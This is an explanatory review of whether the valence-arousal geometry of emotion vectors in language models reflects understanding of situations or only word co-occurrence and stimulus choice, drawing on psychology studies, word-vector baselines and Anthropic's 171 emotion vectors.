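# Word co-occurrence and stimulus choice as confounds in studies of emotion geometry in language models

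## How emotion geometry is measured, and how word use could produce it

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers can treat that list as a point in space, collect the points for texts about emotions such as joy, fear and boredom, and see which emotions lie close together and in which directions they spread out. This arrangement is the model's emotion geometry. In several models, it resembles the arrangement psychologists have found in people's judgements of emotion words.

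The resemblance could have more than one cause. A model might represent what a situation means to the person in it. But a system that records only word co-occurrence (how often words appear near each other, or near the same other words) may arrive at a similar arrangement. *Grief*, for example, tends to appear near *funeral* and *tears*. The researcher's choice of stimulus set, the emotion words and texts given to the model, also affects the result. Co-occurrence and stimulus choice are therefore possible confounds, meaning alternative causes that a study has to separate from the one it is testing.

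### Two accounts of how emotions are arranged

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. Delight and contentment have high valence, while grief and disgust have low valence. Psychologists usually measure it by asking people to rate single words on a scale, and they publish the average ratings. Researchers compare language models against these averages and the matching ones for arousal.

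Arousal is how activated an emotion is, on a scale from sleep through relaxation and alertness to frenzy. It differs from the strength of a feeling, since a deep depression can be overwhelming and still leave a person inert. It is also distinct from valence, since fury is unpleasant and elation pleasant, but both are high in arousal.

The circumplex arranges emotions around a circle whose axes are valence and arousal. *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (Russell, 1980) places pleasure, excitement, arousal, distress, displeasure, depression, sleepiness and relaxation around the circle in that order, 45 degrees apart. Under this model, emotion words should spread around the circle without large gaps, and opposites such as excitement and depression should lie on opposite sides.

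A basic-emotion structure groups emotions into a few separate families, such as anger, fear, sadness and joy. Ekman (1992), in *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, held that emotions evolved to deal with fundamental life tasks, and that each has its own signal, physiology and typical causes. On this account, emotions should form tight clusters with space between them. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and activated, so a circumplex puts them side by side, whereas a basic-emotion structure keeps them apart. A set of emotion vectors can partly fit both patterns, with clusters spaced around a rough circle.

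### From emotion words to a map

The usual reference point is the procedure that Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) applied to 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. Hollowell (2026) specified each of its parameters in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* in order to repeat it on Google's Gemma 2.

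1. The researcher chooses a list of emotion words.
2. The researcher obtains texts for each word. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write short stories, on the same topics for every emotion, under an emotion-word ban: an instruction that a story must convey the emotion without its name or direct synonyms.
3. The model processes each text, and the researcher averages its activations over the tokens at one layer, often about two-thirds of the way through the network. The average starts at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
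4. The researcher averages again over all texts for one emotion and subtracts the mean over all emotions. The result is that emotion's vector.
5. A neutral clean-up removes from every emotion vector the directions that vary most in emotionally neutral text.
6. The researcher looks for the main axes of the cleaned vectors, or sorts them into groups.
7. For words that also have human ratings, the researcher correlates each word's position on an axis with its rating. Both studies use ratings that Russell and Albert Mehrabian published in 1977, which cover 45 of the 171 words.

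Other studies change one or more of these steps. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) used human-written online comments that already carried emotion labels instead of generated stories, and subtracted the mean of the *other* emotions instead of the mean of all of them. If m_e is the mean activation for emotion e and m is the mean over n equally weighted emotions, subtracting the mean of the others gives n/(n − 1) × (m_e − m), which has the same direction as m_e − m and is slightly longer. With either method, the vector for *afraid* represents how texts about fear differ from the average text in that study, so a different set of emotions would give a different vector.

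To clean a vector v in step 5, the researcher runs the model on a set of neutral dialogues and finds the directions that together explain half the variance of the resulting activations. If U is the matrix whose columns are those directions, the cleaned vector is v − UUᵀv. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, suggests that these directions mostly encode such things as word frequency, length and formatting, but does not measure their content. Removing them could also remove some emotional information, so Khan and colleagues report results with and without this step.

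Researchers can compare two vectors using cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It measures how closely the vectors' directions match, regardless of their lengths. It equals 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for vectors in opposite directions.

Principal components are the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, numbered in descending order of variance (PC1, PC2, PC3 and so on). The calculation uses no human ratings, so any alignment between PC1 and valence comes from the vectors themselves rather than from fitting to ratings. The sign of each component is arbitrary, and when two components explain nearly equal shares of the variance, a small change in the data can rotate them or swap their order. Arousal may then line up with PC2 in one analysis and partly with PC3 in another.

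*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) instead uses regression to fit each axis as the weighted mixture of several components that best predicts valence or arousal scores taken from the model's own reports. A fitted axis can show that arousal is recoverable from the vectors, but not that arousal is one of the main ways in which they differ. PC1 and PC2 test that stronger claim.

Researchers commonly group emotions into families with k-means, an algorithm that divides the vectors into a number of groups chosen in advance. The algorithm starts randomly, so two runs on the same vectors can produce different groups. The adjusted Rand index measures how well two groupings agree. It counts the pairs of emotions that both groupings put together or both keep apart, and corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. It can also be used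 to compare the families found in two models.

Representational similarity compares two whole geometries. The researcher tabulates the cosine similarity between every pair of emotions in each of two models, then measures how well the two tables match. For 171 emotions, each table has 14,535 distinct pairs. Because the method compares only pairwise similarities, it works even when the two models' vectors have different numbers of entries. Two tables can match well because both separate pleasant from unpleasant words, even if they differ in finer detail.

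Other studies test whether emotion can be decoded from single texts. A linear probe is a classifier that scores each text by a weighted sum of its activations. Projecting a text onto an emotion vector is one version of this. Researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen text about the target emotion scores higher than a randomly chosen text about something else. An AUC of 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 1 means perfect separation. A fair test needs texts, and preferably topics, that were not used to build the probe. Even then, as Khan and colleagues stress, a successful probe shows only that the information is available in the activations. The model may not use it in its predictions.

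### Baselines without context

A static word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, learned from co-occurrence and the same in every sentence. GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText are the best-known collections, and the commonly used versions have 300 numbers per word. To represent a story, a researcher averages the vectors of its words and ignores their order. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, gives the example of *sharp*, which has the same vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit". An average of word vectors cannot properly represent negation or show who did what to whom.

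Averaged static vectors are useful as a baseline because they are so crude. If they pass a test that researchers had taken as evidence of emotion concepts in a language model, then passing that test does not require any processing of context. If the language model does better than the baseline, the improvement may come from an understanding of the situation or simply from better word associations. Barenholtz describes the baseline as a floor because a language model learns from far more text and could hold much richer word associations than a single averaged vector can.

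The language model's embedding table, which holds a fixed vector for each token before any layer has processed the text, provides a similar baseline. Hollowell looked up these vectors for the same stories, averaged them from the 50th token onward, and applied the same subtraction and clean-up as for the deeper layers. Only the layers' computation was left out, so any difference between the two results comes from the layers. However, the table is not quite a neutral record of word use, because training adjusts it together with the layers.

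### How word counts can produce a circle

It may not be obvious that counting words could yield anything as orderly as a circle or an axis. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, proved that it can. Their starting point is P_ij, the probability that words i and j appear within the same short stretch of text, and P_i P_j, the value it would have if the two words occurred independently. They combine these into a table with the entries

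M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)].

An entry in this table is positive when two words appear together more often than chance predicts, and negative when they appear together less often. Word-vector methods like Word2Vec in effect learn the table's strongest patterns (its leading eigenvectors), which become the principal components of the word vectors.

If how often two months of the year occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar, each row in a table of their co-occurrence counts is the previous row shifted by one place. The patterns in any such table are waves, and when co-occurrence falls off steadily with distance, the strongest are a sine and a cosine that go once around the year. Plotting each month by its value on these two waves gives a circle. For a series with two ends, such as historical years, the strongest pattern instead runs broadly from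 one end to the other, much like an axis. Karkada and colleagues found matching shapes in the internal representations of large language models.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) uses about 17 million words of English Wikipedia to build a 12-by-12 table that records only how often the names of the months occur near one another. The table's first two principal components arrange the months in a circle. The word *may* appeared 19,115 times, about six times as often as the other months, mostly as a verb, so the analysis kept only the 3,129 occurrences that looked like dates.

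When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months occurred together, the months still formed a circle in vectors of moderate size. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the time of year, which carry the pattern even without direct links between months. Similarly, deleting emotion words from a text may not remove a pattern that the surrounding words also carry.

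Their paper does not study emotions. Months come in a known order with equal spacing, but emotion words may not have such regular statistics. The theory makes it plausible that word use alone could produce a valence axis or a circumplex, but establishing whether it does requires data on emotion words.

### Four explanations of the same result

Keeman (2026), in *AIPsy-Affect*, states the basic problem with the sentence "I am furious". A probe that responds to it may have detected anger, or it may have detected the word *furious*. A slightly longer sentence brings out two more possibilities:

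"Furious, he slammed down the phone: the bank had sold his mother's house."

If the activations for this sentence lie close to a model's anger vector, the cause could be the emotion word itself or the vocabulary that usually accompanies it, here *slammed*. It could also be the topic, if the study's texts about anger dealt with banks and family property more often than its other texts did. Or the model may represent the emotional meaning of the situation, in which an institution has wronged someone's mother. All four explanations predict the same result, so more sentences of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

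Changing the wording of a stimulus can test whether vocabulary explains a result. A ban on emotion words removes *furious* but leaves *slammed*, so Barenholtz argues that a ban does not rule out an explanation based on vocabulary. A keyword-free vignette, a short scene written to evoke an emotion without emotion vocabulary, removes both words but keeps the topic and the situation: "He put down the phone. The bank had sold his mother's house." A matched neutral version keeps the people, objects and length but removes what is at stake: "He put down the phone. The bank had valued his mother's house." If a model's activations still separate these two versions, neither an emotion word nor the broad topic can be the reason.

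A matched pair reduces the role of vocabulary but does not remove it, because *sold* and *valued* tend to appear near different words. It is also easier to detect that something is at stake than to identify the emotion, and the house sale could provoke grief as easily as anger. To control for topic, researchers can write about every emotion in the same range of settings. Keeman crosses eight emotions with six kinds of situation, so that a response to financial betrayal in general is not mistaken for a response to rage.

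### Choices that can move the axes

Three decisions about the stimulus set can change the geometry even when the model stays the same. The first is which emotion words to include. Principal components describe the variation among the chosen words, so a list with few calm emotions leaves little variation in arousal for PC2 to capture. The list also determines the mean subtracted in step 4, which affects every cosine similarity.

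The kind of text also matters, because single emotion words, generated stories and online comments differ in length, style and how explicitly they express emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues caution that vectors from generated stories may be skewed towards stereotyped or explicit expressions of emotion. In human-written comments, topic varies with emotion, since people tend to express gratitude and anger about different things.

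The balance between categories can also affect PC1. Adding ten near-synonyms of *afraid* gives fear more weight in the calculation without introducing a new emotion. Having more unpleasant words than pleasant ones can have a similar effect. A related problem in labelled collections of real text is that some emotions have many more examples than others. Khan and colleagues handle this by averaging within each emotion first and then weighting every emotion equally. This keeps the common emotions from dominating the mean, but it doesn't correct a list in which one family of emotions supplies most of the words.

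## The circumplex in human judgements and in word co-occurrence

Psychologists had evidence for the circumplex decades before anyone looked for it in a language model. Most of that evidence consists of people's judgements about words, so part of the circle found in human data may come from vocabulary rather than feeling. Later work on word vectors showed that text alone carries a good deal of information about valence and, less clearly, about arousal.

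### Russell's four tasks

Russell chose 28 English words to represent the range of affect, which includes moods and states such as tiredness as well as emotions. The list included *delighted*, *astonished*, *angry* and *gloomy*, but also *sleepy* and *at ease*, which would not appear on a list of basic emotions.

In the first task, 36 students sorted each word into one of eight categories, one for each point on Russell's circle. They then arranged the category names around a circle, with similar feelings close together and opposite feelings across from each other. There are 2,520 possible arrangements, not counting rotations and reflections, and ten students produced the one Russell had predicted. Russell also correlated the distances in each student's circle with the predicted distances. The median correlation was .80, and the lowest was .19.

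Russell turned the sorting into a map by giving each category its theoretical angle, with pleasure at 0 degrees, and averaging the angles of the categories that students had chosen for each word. *Happy* came out at 7.8 degrees, *excited* at 48.6 and *tense* at 92.8. Unpleasant, activated words such as *angry* and *frustrated* came next, followed by *miserable* at 188.7, *sad* at 207.5 and *sleepy* at 271.9. After a gap, *calm* was at 316.2, and *pleased* was last at 353.2. The circular result is partly built into this method, because Russell had put the categories on a circle beforehand. Words could still have fallen near the centre if students had disagreed about them, but agreement was high for all 28.

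The second task did not require this assumption. Another 34 students, none of whom had taken a psychology course, sorted the words into groups of similar feelings, using 4, 7, 10 and then 13 groups. Russell counted two words as more similar the more often a student grouped them together, and gave more weight to sortings with more groups. He then mapped the words using multidimensional scaling, which places similar items close together in a space. Stress, a measure of how badly a map fits the judgements, fell from .288 with one dimension to .073 with two, but only to .053 with three. Two dimensions were therefore enough, and the words again lay in roughly circular order.

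For the third map, Russell plotted average ratings of each word's pleasantness and arousal, mostly from earlier studies. Each of the three maps accounted for 94 or 95% of the variance in the others. Across the 28 words, the two ratings were almost uncorrelated (r = .03), as the circumplex requires. However, the correlation depends on the choice of words as well as on affect. A list with more words like *excited* and *bored*, and fewer like *angry* and *calm*, would have produced a positive correlation.

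In the fourth task, Russell had 343 students rate how accurately each of 518 adjectives described their own feelings that day. He then analysed the 28 words of interest, using close synonyms for two that were missing. The first two principal components explained 45.8% of the variance and again gave a rough circle, though *depressed*, *sad* and *gloomy* moved closer to the unpleasant end of the valence axis.

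The next three components added 13.1%. When Russell rotated all five to make them easier to label, two contrasted happy with sad and tense with relaxed, and the other three corresponded to sleepiness, anger and alarm. Anger and alarm look more like the separate families of a basic-emotion structure. Russell found that the five components were not independent and that two broader dimensions accounted for 70.3% of their variance, but the self-reports clearly had structure that a circle does not capture.

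### Word meaning or remembered feelings

Russell pointed out that judgements and self-reports measure different things. In a sorting task, *happy* lies close to *delighted* because the words overlap in meaning. In self-reports, two words can also correlate because the feelings they name tend to occur together. Russell compared this to mental age and weight, which are distinct but increase together in children. Scales of pleasantness and arousal correlated at .36 in the students' self-reports, against .03 in the word ratings. Russell suggested that such a correlation appears when people are delighted more often than tranquil and bored more often than angry, as these students were.

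In 1997, Ulrich Schimmack and Rainer Reisenzein went further and proposed that people judge two emotions to be similar because they remember feeling them together. On that view, the circle in similarity ratings reflects which emotions people experience together rather than what the emotion words mean. Feldman Barrett and Fossum tested the idea in *Mental representations of affect knowledge* (2001) by collecting similarity ratings and emotion diaries from the same people.

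In Feldman Barrett and Fossum's first study, 16 people rated the similarity in meaning of all 120 pairs of 16 affect words. Three times a day for 90 days, they also rated how strongly each word described their feelings at that moment. For each person, the researchers correlated the similarity ratings with how closely the feelings rose and fell together in the diary. The correlations ranged from .31 to .72, with a mean of .55.

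Differences between people count against the memory account, although that result seems to support it. Some people's diaries gave a circle and others gave a flattened ellipse in which one dimension dominated, but everyone's similarity ratings gave nearly the same circle. If people judged similarity from memory, those whose nervousness and sadness usually coincided should have rated *nervous* and *sad* as more alike than other people did. Instead, they gave the pair an average of 3.4 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for the rest. Feldman Barrett and Fossum made 12 comparisons of this kind and found no significant differences, but with only 16 people they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

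Their second study followed 42 students for 60 days and collected similarity ratings before and after. The average relationship between the diaries and the first ratings was .57, so the diaries accounted for about a third of the variance. The second ratings moved slightly towards what the students had recorded in the meantime (a standardised coefficient of .21). After allowing for the diaries, the first ratings still strongly predicted the second (.66), so people were also drawing on some stable knowledge. Adding valence and arousal ratings of the words from 65 other students reduced that figure to .48. Part of the stable knowledge was therefore how pleasant and how activated people generally take each word to be.

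The two sources are hard to separate completely, because such a diary also relies on words. Someone who thinks *calm* and *relaxed* mean almost the same thing will tend to give them similar ratings, so the diary will show the two feelings occurring together. For this reason, Feldman Barrett and Fossum suspected that their analysis understated the role of word meaning. They held that children learn emotion concepts both from what others tell them and from their own experience, and did not claim that people learn such meanings from text alone.

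Human ratings of emotion words largely reflect what speakers of a language agree the words mean, rather than measuring feeling directly. A high correlation between these ratings and a language model trained on those speakers' text may therefore show only that both reflect the same agreement.

### Two axes from sixteen counts

Text can reflect such an agreement even if no one states it. Suppose a small collection of text contains four emotion words, and a researcher counts how often each one appears near *good*, *bad*, *loud* and *quiet*. In the invented counts below, every column has a mean of 5, so subtracting 5 from every count centres the table.

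| Word | Counts near good, bad, loud, quiet | Centred counts | PC1 | PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| excited | 8, 2, 6, 4 | 3, −3, 1, −1 | 4.24 | 1.41 |
| calm | 8, 2, 4, 6 | 3, −3, −1, 1 | 4.24 | −1.41 |
| angry | 2, 8, 6, 4 | −3, 3, 1, −1 | −4.24 | 1.41 |
| sad | 2, 8, 4, 6 | −3, 3, −1, 1 | −4.24 | −1.41 |

The centred rows vary most along (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2. This direction is PC1, and it is valence, because it contrasts *good* with *bad*. The position of *excited* on it is (3 + 3)/√2, or 4.24. The squares of the four positions add up to 72, and the squares of all the entries in the centred table add up to 80, so PC1 explains 90% of the variance. The remaining 8, or 10%, lies along PC2, which is (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2. PC2 is arousal, because it contrasts *loud* with *quiet*.

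No emotion word in this table appears next to another. *Excited* and *calm* fall on the same side of the valence axis only because both appear more often with *good* than with *bad*. *Excited* and *sad* are exact opposites, with a cosine similarity of −1, as the circumplex predicts. Valence is the first axis because the counts for *good* and *bad* differ by 6 within each row, while those for *loud* and *quiet* differ by 2, and squaring these differences gives a ratio of 9 to 1. If the differences were reversed, arousal would be the first axis. An unbalanced list of emotion words could also rotate the axes.

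The example shows that shared contexts alone can produce a strong valence axis and a weaker arousal axis, but not that real text has counts like these. The contexts also make this result more likely, since two of the four are words of praise and blame. Four words cannot test for a full circumplex, because the corners of any rectangle lie on a circle.

### What the main components of real word vectors contain

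In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues asked people to rate many kinds of concepts on scales between opposites, such as *dirty* and *clean*. Three factors kept appearing, roughly corresponding to valence, arousal and dominance (how far something is in control rather than controlled). *Predicting Lexical Norms* (Vankrunkelsven, Verheyen and colleagues, 2018) reports that valence accounted for 16 to 34% of the variance in word meaning, dominance for 7 to 8% and arousal for 5 to 6%. People's judgements of words in general therefore show the same pattern that researchers later found in language models, with valence a much stronger factor than arousal.

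Word vectors learned from text reproduce only part of the circumplex. In Google's Word2Vec vectors, trained on news articles, the first principal component over 12,344 English words correlates most strongly with word frequency (r = .42) and the second with concreteness (.64), which separates words like *compressor* and *duct* from words like *cynical*. Valence appears in the fifth component (.50) and dominance in the seventh (.38). None of the leading components mainly follows arousal, and the closest, the concreteness component, has a correlation of only .27 with it.

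This is a harder test than the one researchers give language models, because most of the 12,344 words have nothing to do with emotion. A list of emotion words leaves out words like "compressor" and "duct", so differences in concreteness explain less of the variance and valence can rank higher. Arousal might rank higher too, but these vectors provide no direct evidence that it would. They do show that valence is a major dimension of word use even when nobody has selected the words for their emotional meaning.

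### Predicting ratings from a word's neighbours

As with the fitted axes in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, a dimension can be absent from the leading components and still be recoverable from the vectors. Several groups of psychologists have tested this by predicting human ratings of words. A common method is to find the *k* words whose vectors are most similar to the target's and average their ratings:

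predicted rating of w = (1/k) × (sum of the ratings of the k nearest words).

Vankrunkelsven and colleagues applied this to 2,831 Dutch words, leaving out each word's own rating when predicting it. They built one set of vectors from text, mostly newspapers and magazines, by counting how often words stood in grammatical relations to each other, such as subject and object. They built a second set from word associations, using responses from more than 70,000 people who gave the first three words that came to mind for a cue. The table shows how the predictions from each set correlated with human ratings, along with three earlier results for English text that they cite from Bestgen and Vincze, from Recchia and Louwerse, and from Mandera and colleagues.

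| Source of the predictions | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| English text, Bestgen and Vincze | .71 | .56 |
| English text, Recchia and Louwerse | .74 | .57 |
| English text, Mandera and colleagues | .69 | .48 |
| Dutch text, Vankrunkelsven and colleagues | .78 | .73 |
| Dutch word associations, Vankrunkelsven and colleagues | .91 | .84 |
| English word associations, Vankrunkelsven and colleagues | .86 | .69 |

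Arousal is much harder to predict than valence in English, but only slightly harder in Dutch. One likely reason is that the English arousal ratings are noisier. The Dutch ratings averaged 64 people per word, and agreement between two random halves of the raters was .99 for valence and .97 for arousal. The large English collection had about 20 raters per word, with agreement of .91 for valence but only .69 for arousal. Noise in the ratings limits how well any prediction can correlate with them, and the standard correction is to divide the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. For arousal predicted from English associations, that gives .69/√.69, or .83, close to the corrected Dutch figure of .85.

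An arousal axis in a language model could therefore look weak partly because of flaws in the ratings used to check it. Such flaws affect only the axis's correlation with the ratings and cannot explain why a component has little variance.

Associations explained 22% of the variance in valence that the Dutch text vectors left unexplained, and 18% for arousal. Text added only 2 to 3% beyond associations. This may be because people use the same mental processes to give associations and ratings. Vankrunkelsven and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the two kinds of vector predicted concreteness equally well (.87). If they are right, people's associations contain emotional information that text vectors based on simple co-occurrence miss.

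### Basic-emotion labels as reference points

Another approach is to locate words by their similarity to a few named emotions. In *Avoid violence, rioting, and outrage; approach celebration, delight, and strength* (2014), Westbury, Keith and colleagues compared 12 sets of emotion labels that researchers had proposed over more than a century. They built word vectors from 12.7 billion words of posts to Usenet discussion groups. For each set, they computed the cosine similarity between every label and each of 10,931 rated words. They then fitted a weighted sum of these similarities to the ratings for half of the words and tested it on the other half.

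Across the 12 sets, the average correlation was .49 for valence and .17 for arousal. Ekman's original six labels (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) reached .50 and .13. Six labels that Wilhelm Wundt proposed in 1896 as the ends of three dimensions, such as *pleasant* and *unpleasant*, did about as well on valence (.53) and better on arousal (.21). The results therefore give little reason to describe word use by families rather than dimensions. Almost any varied set of emotion names will recover valence, because a word that resembles the pleasant labels more than the unpleasant ones is usually pleasant.

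Westbury and colleagues then pooled all 78 labels and searched for the best eight. For valence, the correlation rose to .60, and the selected labels included *joy*, *pleasure* and *strong* on the positive side and *rage*, *sadness* and *weak* on the negative side. For arousal, the correlation reached only .27. Similarity to *lust*, *panic* and *humiliation* raised predicted arousal, and similarity to *sadness* and *pleasant* lowered it.

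Noisy ratings explain part of this shortfall, since two independent collections of human ratings agreed at .81 for valence and only .51 for arousal. The method may explain more of it. Averaging over neighbouring words reached .48 to .57 for arousal in English, even though the texts and word lists differed between the studies. Text seems to contain information about arousal that similarity to a handful of emotion names extracts poorly, so a researcher who relied on those names alone would underestimate what co-occurrence can provide.

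Westbury and colleagues also estimated valence and arousal for 23,211 words. Plotted against each other, the two formed a U shape instead of a filled circle: strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant words tended to be arousing, and almost no words were extremely calm. A sample of ordinary vocabulary would therefore leave the lower part of the circumplex sparse. Russell's words covered the full circle partly because he had chosen them to represent the whole domain.

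### Whether co-occurrence explains the structure away

Structure that word counts can produce may still reflect emotion. People feel both grief and sorrow after a death, and writers who describe deaths use both words alongside *funeral* and *loss*. The two words have similar counts because they are used about similar situations. A map made from such counts could therefore be a good map of how emotions are related, even though it was made entirely from text.

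Something learned from word use can still be true, and there are clear cases of this outside emotion. The circle of months that Karkada and colleagues derived from word counts is correct, because the calendar repeats every year. Static word vectors also hold information about the physical world. Objects fall in order of size along the line from the vector for *small* to the vector for *big*, much as people would order them.

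Lenci, Lebani and Passaro (2018), in *The Emotions of Abstract Words*, show how both readings can fit the same data. They gave each of 417 Italian nouns an emotion score by comparing its vector with those of words that people strongly associate with joy, anger, disgust, fear, sadness and trust. They also scored the 100 words most closely tied to each noun in text. The nouns' scores correlated at .91 with those of their associated words, so emotional nouns mostly appear among other emotional words. *Pollution*, for example, might seem unpleasant partly because it appears near *danger*, *sick* and *harm*.

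The nouns were of interest because abstract words carry more emotion than concrete ones, which some psychologists had taken as evidence that people ground abstract ideas in felt emotion. Lenci and colleagues reply that this emotional content could be a by-product of co-occurrence. They also cite Max Louwerse's hypothesis that language encodes relations in the world, including those people know through their bodies and senses. If that hypothesis is right, emotional content that comes from co-occurrence can still carry real information about emotion.

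The accuracy of that information has to be checked case by case, because word use can also mislead. Westbury and colleagues found that similarity to *pleasant* correlated with valence ratings at .49, while similarity to *unpleasant* barely correlated with them (.006). They suggest that people call a wet walk or a visit to the dentist unpleasant, but would find the word absurdly weak for murder. *Unpleasant* therefore tends to appear near mild complaints, even though it marks the worst end of a rating scale.

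What a co-occurrence origin does remove is a particular inference. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the emotional meaning of situations (M) or has only learned word associations (C). Bayes' rule gives the effect of finding a structure S:

P(M | S) / P(C | S) = [P(S | M) / P(S | C)] × [P(M) / P(C)].

If word associations alone would produce the structure nearly as reliably as an understanding of situations would, the middle ratio is close to 1 and the finding barely changes the odds. The word-vector results suggest that this is roughly true for a valence axis. Arousal is less settled. Text clearly contains information about arousal, but none of these studies tested whether it becomes the second component when the list contains only emotion words. If a language model produced that result and static vectors did not, the finding would be some evidence that the model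 understands situations, though it would not rule out richer word associations.

This standard may seem unfair, because the human circle also seems to depend on word meaning. Feldman Barrett and Fossum found that people share it even when their emotional lives differ. But psychologists have also tested people without supplying emotion words. Russell describes a 1962 experiment by Robert Abelson and Vello Sermat in which people judged how similar pairs of *facial expressions* were. Their judgements also produced two dimensions, one for pleasantness and one closely related to arousal. The judges may have silently used emotion words, but the faces themselves were not text. A model trained only on text has no equivalent source of evidence.

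A system could have an excellent grasp of how people use *afraid* and still fail to recognise a frightening situation when the description contains none of the usual vocabulary. We can't tell from the position of *afraid* on a circle whether the system would recognise it. A defender of the models could answer that knowing how a word is used is the same as knowing what it means, but even if that is right, it is a claim about words.

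## Anthropic's 171 emotion vectors and their controls

Stories come closer to testing whether a model recognises a frightening situation than single words do. Sofroniew and colleagues published 171 emotion vectors in April 2026. They derived the vectors from more than 200,000 stories in which Claude was not supposed to name the emotion, and they added several other controls. Each control rules out a particular explanation, but most do not remove the words that typically accompany an emotion.

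### From 100 topics to 171 vectors

The list of 171 words includes *afraid*, *joyful* and *guilty*, but also *sleepy*, *safe* and *stubborn*. For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total, each about a paragraph long. The topics are mostly everyday events, such as a neighbour wanting to install a fence or two friends applying for the same job.

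The researchers prompted Claude to convey the emotion only through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances. To check the results, they read ten stories for each of thirty emotions. They did not release the full set, but Hollowell generated a new one with the same prompt and coded 300 of its stories. Of these, 298 clearly showed the intended emotion, and none used its name. Hollowell coded them alone, so there is no measure of agreement between readers.

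Claude Sonnet 4.5 then processed the stories it had written. The researchers averaged its activations from the 50th token onward, subtracted the mean over all emotions and applied the clean-up based on neutral texts. These texts were dialogues in which a person asks an AI assistant about topics such as code, history or household tasks, with no emotion or even pleasantries.

The geometry is harder to interpret because the same model wrote the stories and read them to produce the vectors. If Claude describes two emotions in similar terms, their vectors will be similar even if it registers only the words when reading the stories. Part of the geometry may therefore reflect how Claude writes about emotions.

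### The circle and the clusters

PC1 runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and PC2 from angry and playful emotions to serene and reflective ones. Sofroniew and colleagues report in a caption that the two components explain 26% and 15% of the variance, but Hollowell points out that several of their figures are labeled 27% and 14%. Both pairs add up to 41%, so about three-fifths of the variation among the vectors lies outside the plane of the circumplex.

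On the 45 words with human ratings, PC1 correlates with valence at .81 and PC2 with arousal at .66. PC1 therefore shares about 66% of its variance with the valence ratings, and PC2 shares about 44% with the arousal ratings. Both correlations are uncertain because there are so few words. The standard 95% confidence intervals run from about .68 to .89 for valence and from .45 to .80 for arousal. Arousal is also less clearly tied to one component, since it falls on a mixture of PC2 and PC3 that changes with the layer.

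The researchers also had Claude rate all 171 words directly for valence and arousal on a scale from 1 to 7. On the same 45 words, its ratings correlated with human ratings at .92 for valence and .90 for arousal, so they match human judgement more closely than the two leading components do. Across all 171 words, Claude's valence and arousal ratings were almost uncorrelated (−.02), much as people's ratings were for Russell's 28 words. Any link between the axes is therefore unlikely to come from an imbalance in the word list, such as most pleasant words also being calm.

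To look for families, the researchers ran k-means with several numbers of clusters and reported the result for ten. Claude supplied the names.

| Cluster | Number of emotions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exuberant Joy | 20 | happy, excited, optimistic |
| Peaceful Contentment | 9 | calm, serene, safe |
| Compassionate Gratitude | 15 | loving, grateful, relieved |
| Competitive Pride | 9 | proud, greedy, vengeful |
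| Playful Amusement | 2 | amused, playful |
| Depleted Disengagement | 15 | bored, depressed, sleepy |
| Vigilant Suspicion | 3 | paranoid, suspicious, vigilant |
| Hostile Anger | 25 | furious, annoyed, stubborn |
| Fear and Overwhelm | 41 | afraid, disgusted, surprised |
| Despair and Shame | 32 | sad, guilty, nostalgic |

The clusters only partly fit a basic-emotion structure. Anger and joy each have their own cluster, but fear, disgust and surprise, three of Ekman's six original emotions, share one with *embarrassed* and *puzzled*. *Proud* is in the same cluster as *vengeful*, although one is pleasant and the other is not. The researchers chose the number of clusters, so the division into ten does not show that there are ten natural families.

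The arrangement is also fairly stable across layers. The researchers compared the similarities between the vectors at 14 evenly spaced layers in the central part of the network and found that they matched closely from the early-middle layers to the late ones. The layer they chose for most of their results is therefore not a special case, but the arrangement could be this stable whether it comes from vocabulary or from an interpretation of the stories.

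### What each control can exclude

Giving every emotion the same 100 topics prevents the assigned topic from producing the geometry. Let h_et be the mean activation for stories about emotion e on topic t. It can be split into four parts:

h_et = m + a_e + b_t + c_et.

Here m is the overall mean, a_e is the effect of the emotion, b_t is the effect of the topic, and c_et is the effect specific to that combination of emotion and topic. By definition, the topic effects average to zero over all topics, and so do the combination effects for each emotion. Averaging over the 100 topics and subtracting m therefore leaves only a_e.

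However, a_e contains everything that Claude tends to add to a story to convey that emotion, including plot. For example, two of the published stories are about someone learning that a tree they planted is gone. In the happy story, a woman's tree has made way for a children's hospital wing, and her brother has recovered from his illness. In the guilty story, a man's friend has died, and the man has neglected his promise to look after the tree they planted together. Because the stories share a topic, the presence of a tree doesn't distinguish happiness from guilt, but plot details such as recovery and neglect still can.

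The researchers also tested whether the vectors encoded the plots of particular stories. They steered Claude by adding emotion vectors to its activations and asked it what had just happened. Claude did not recount events from the stories, which makes it less likely that the vectors encode specific plots.

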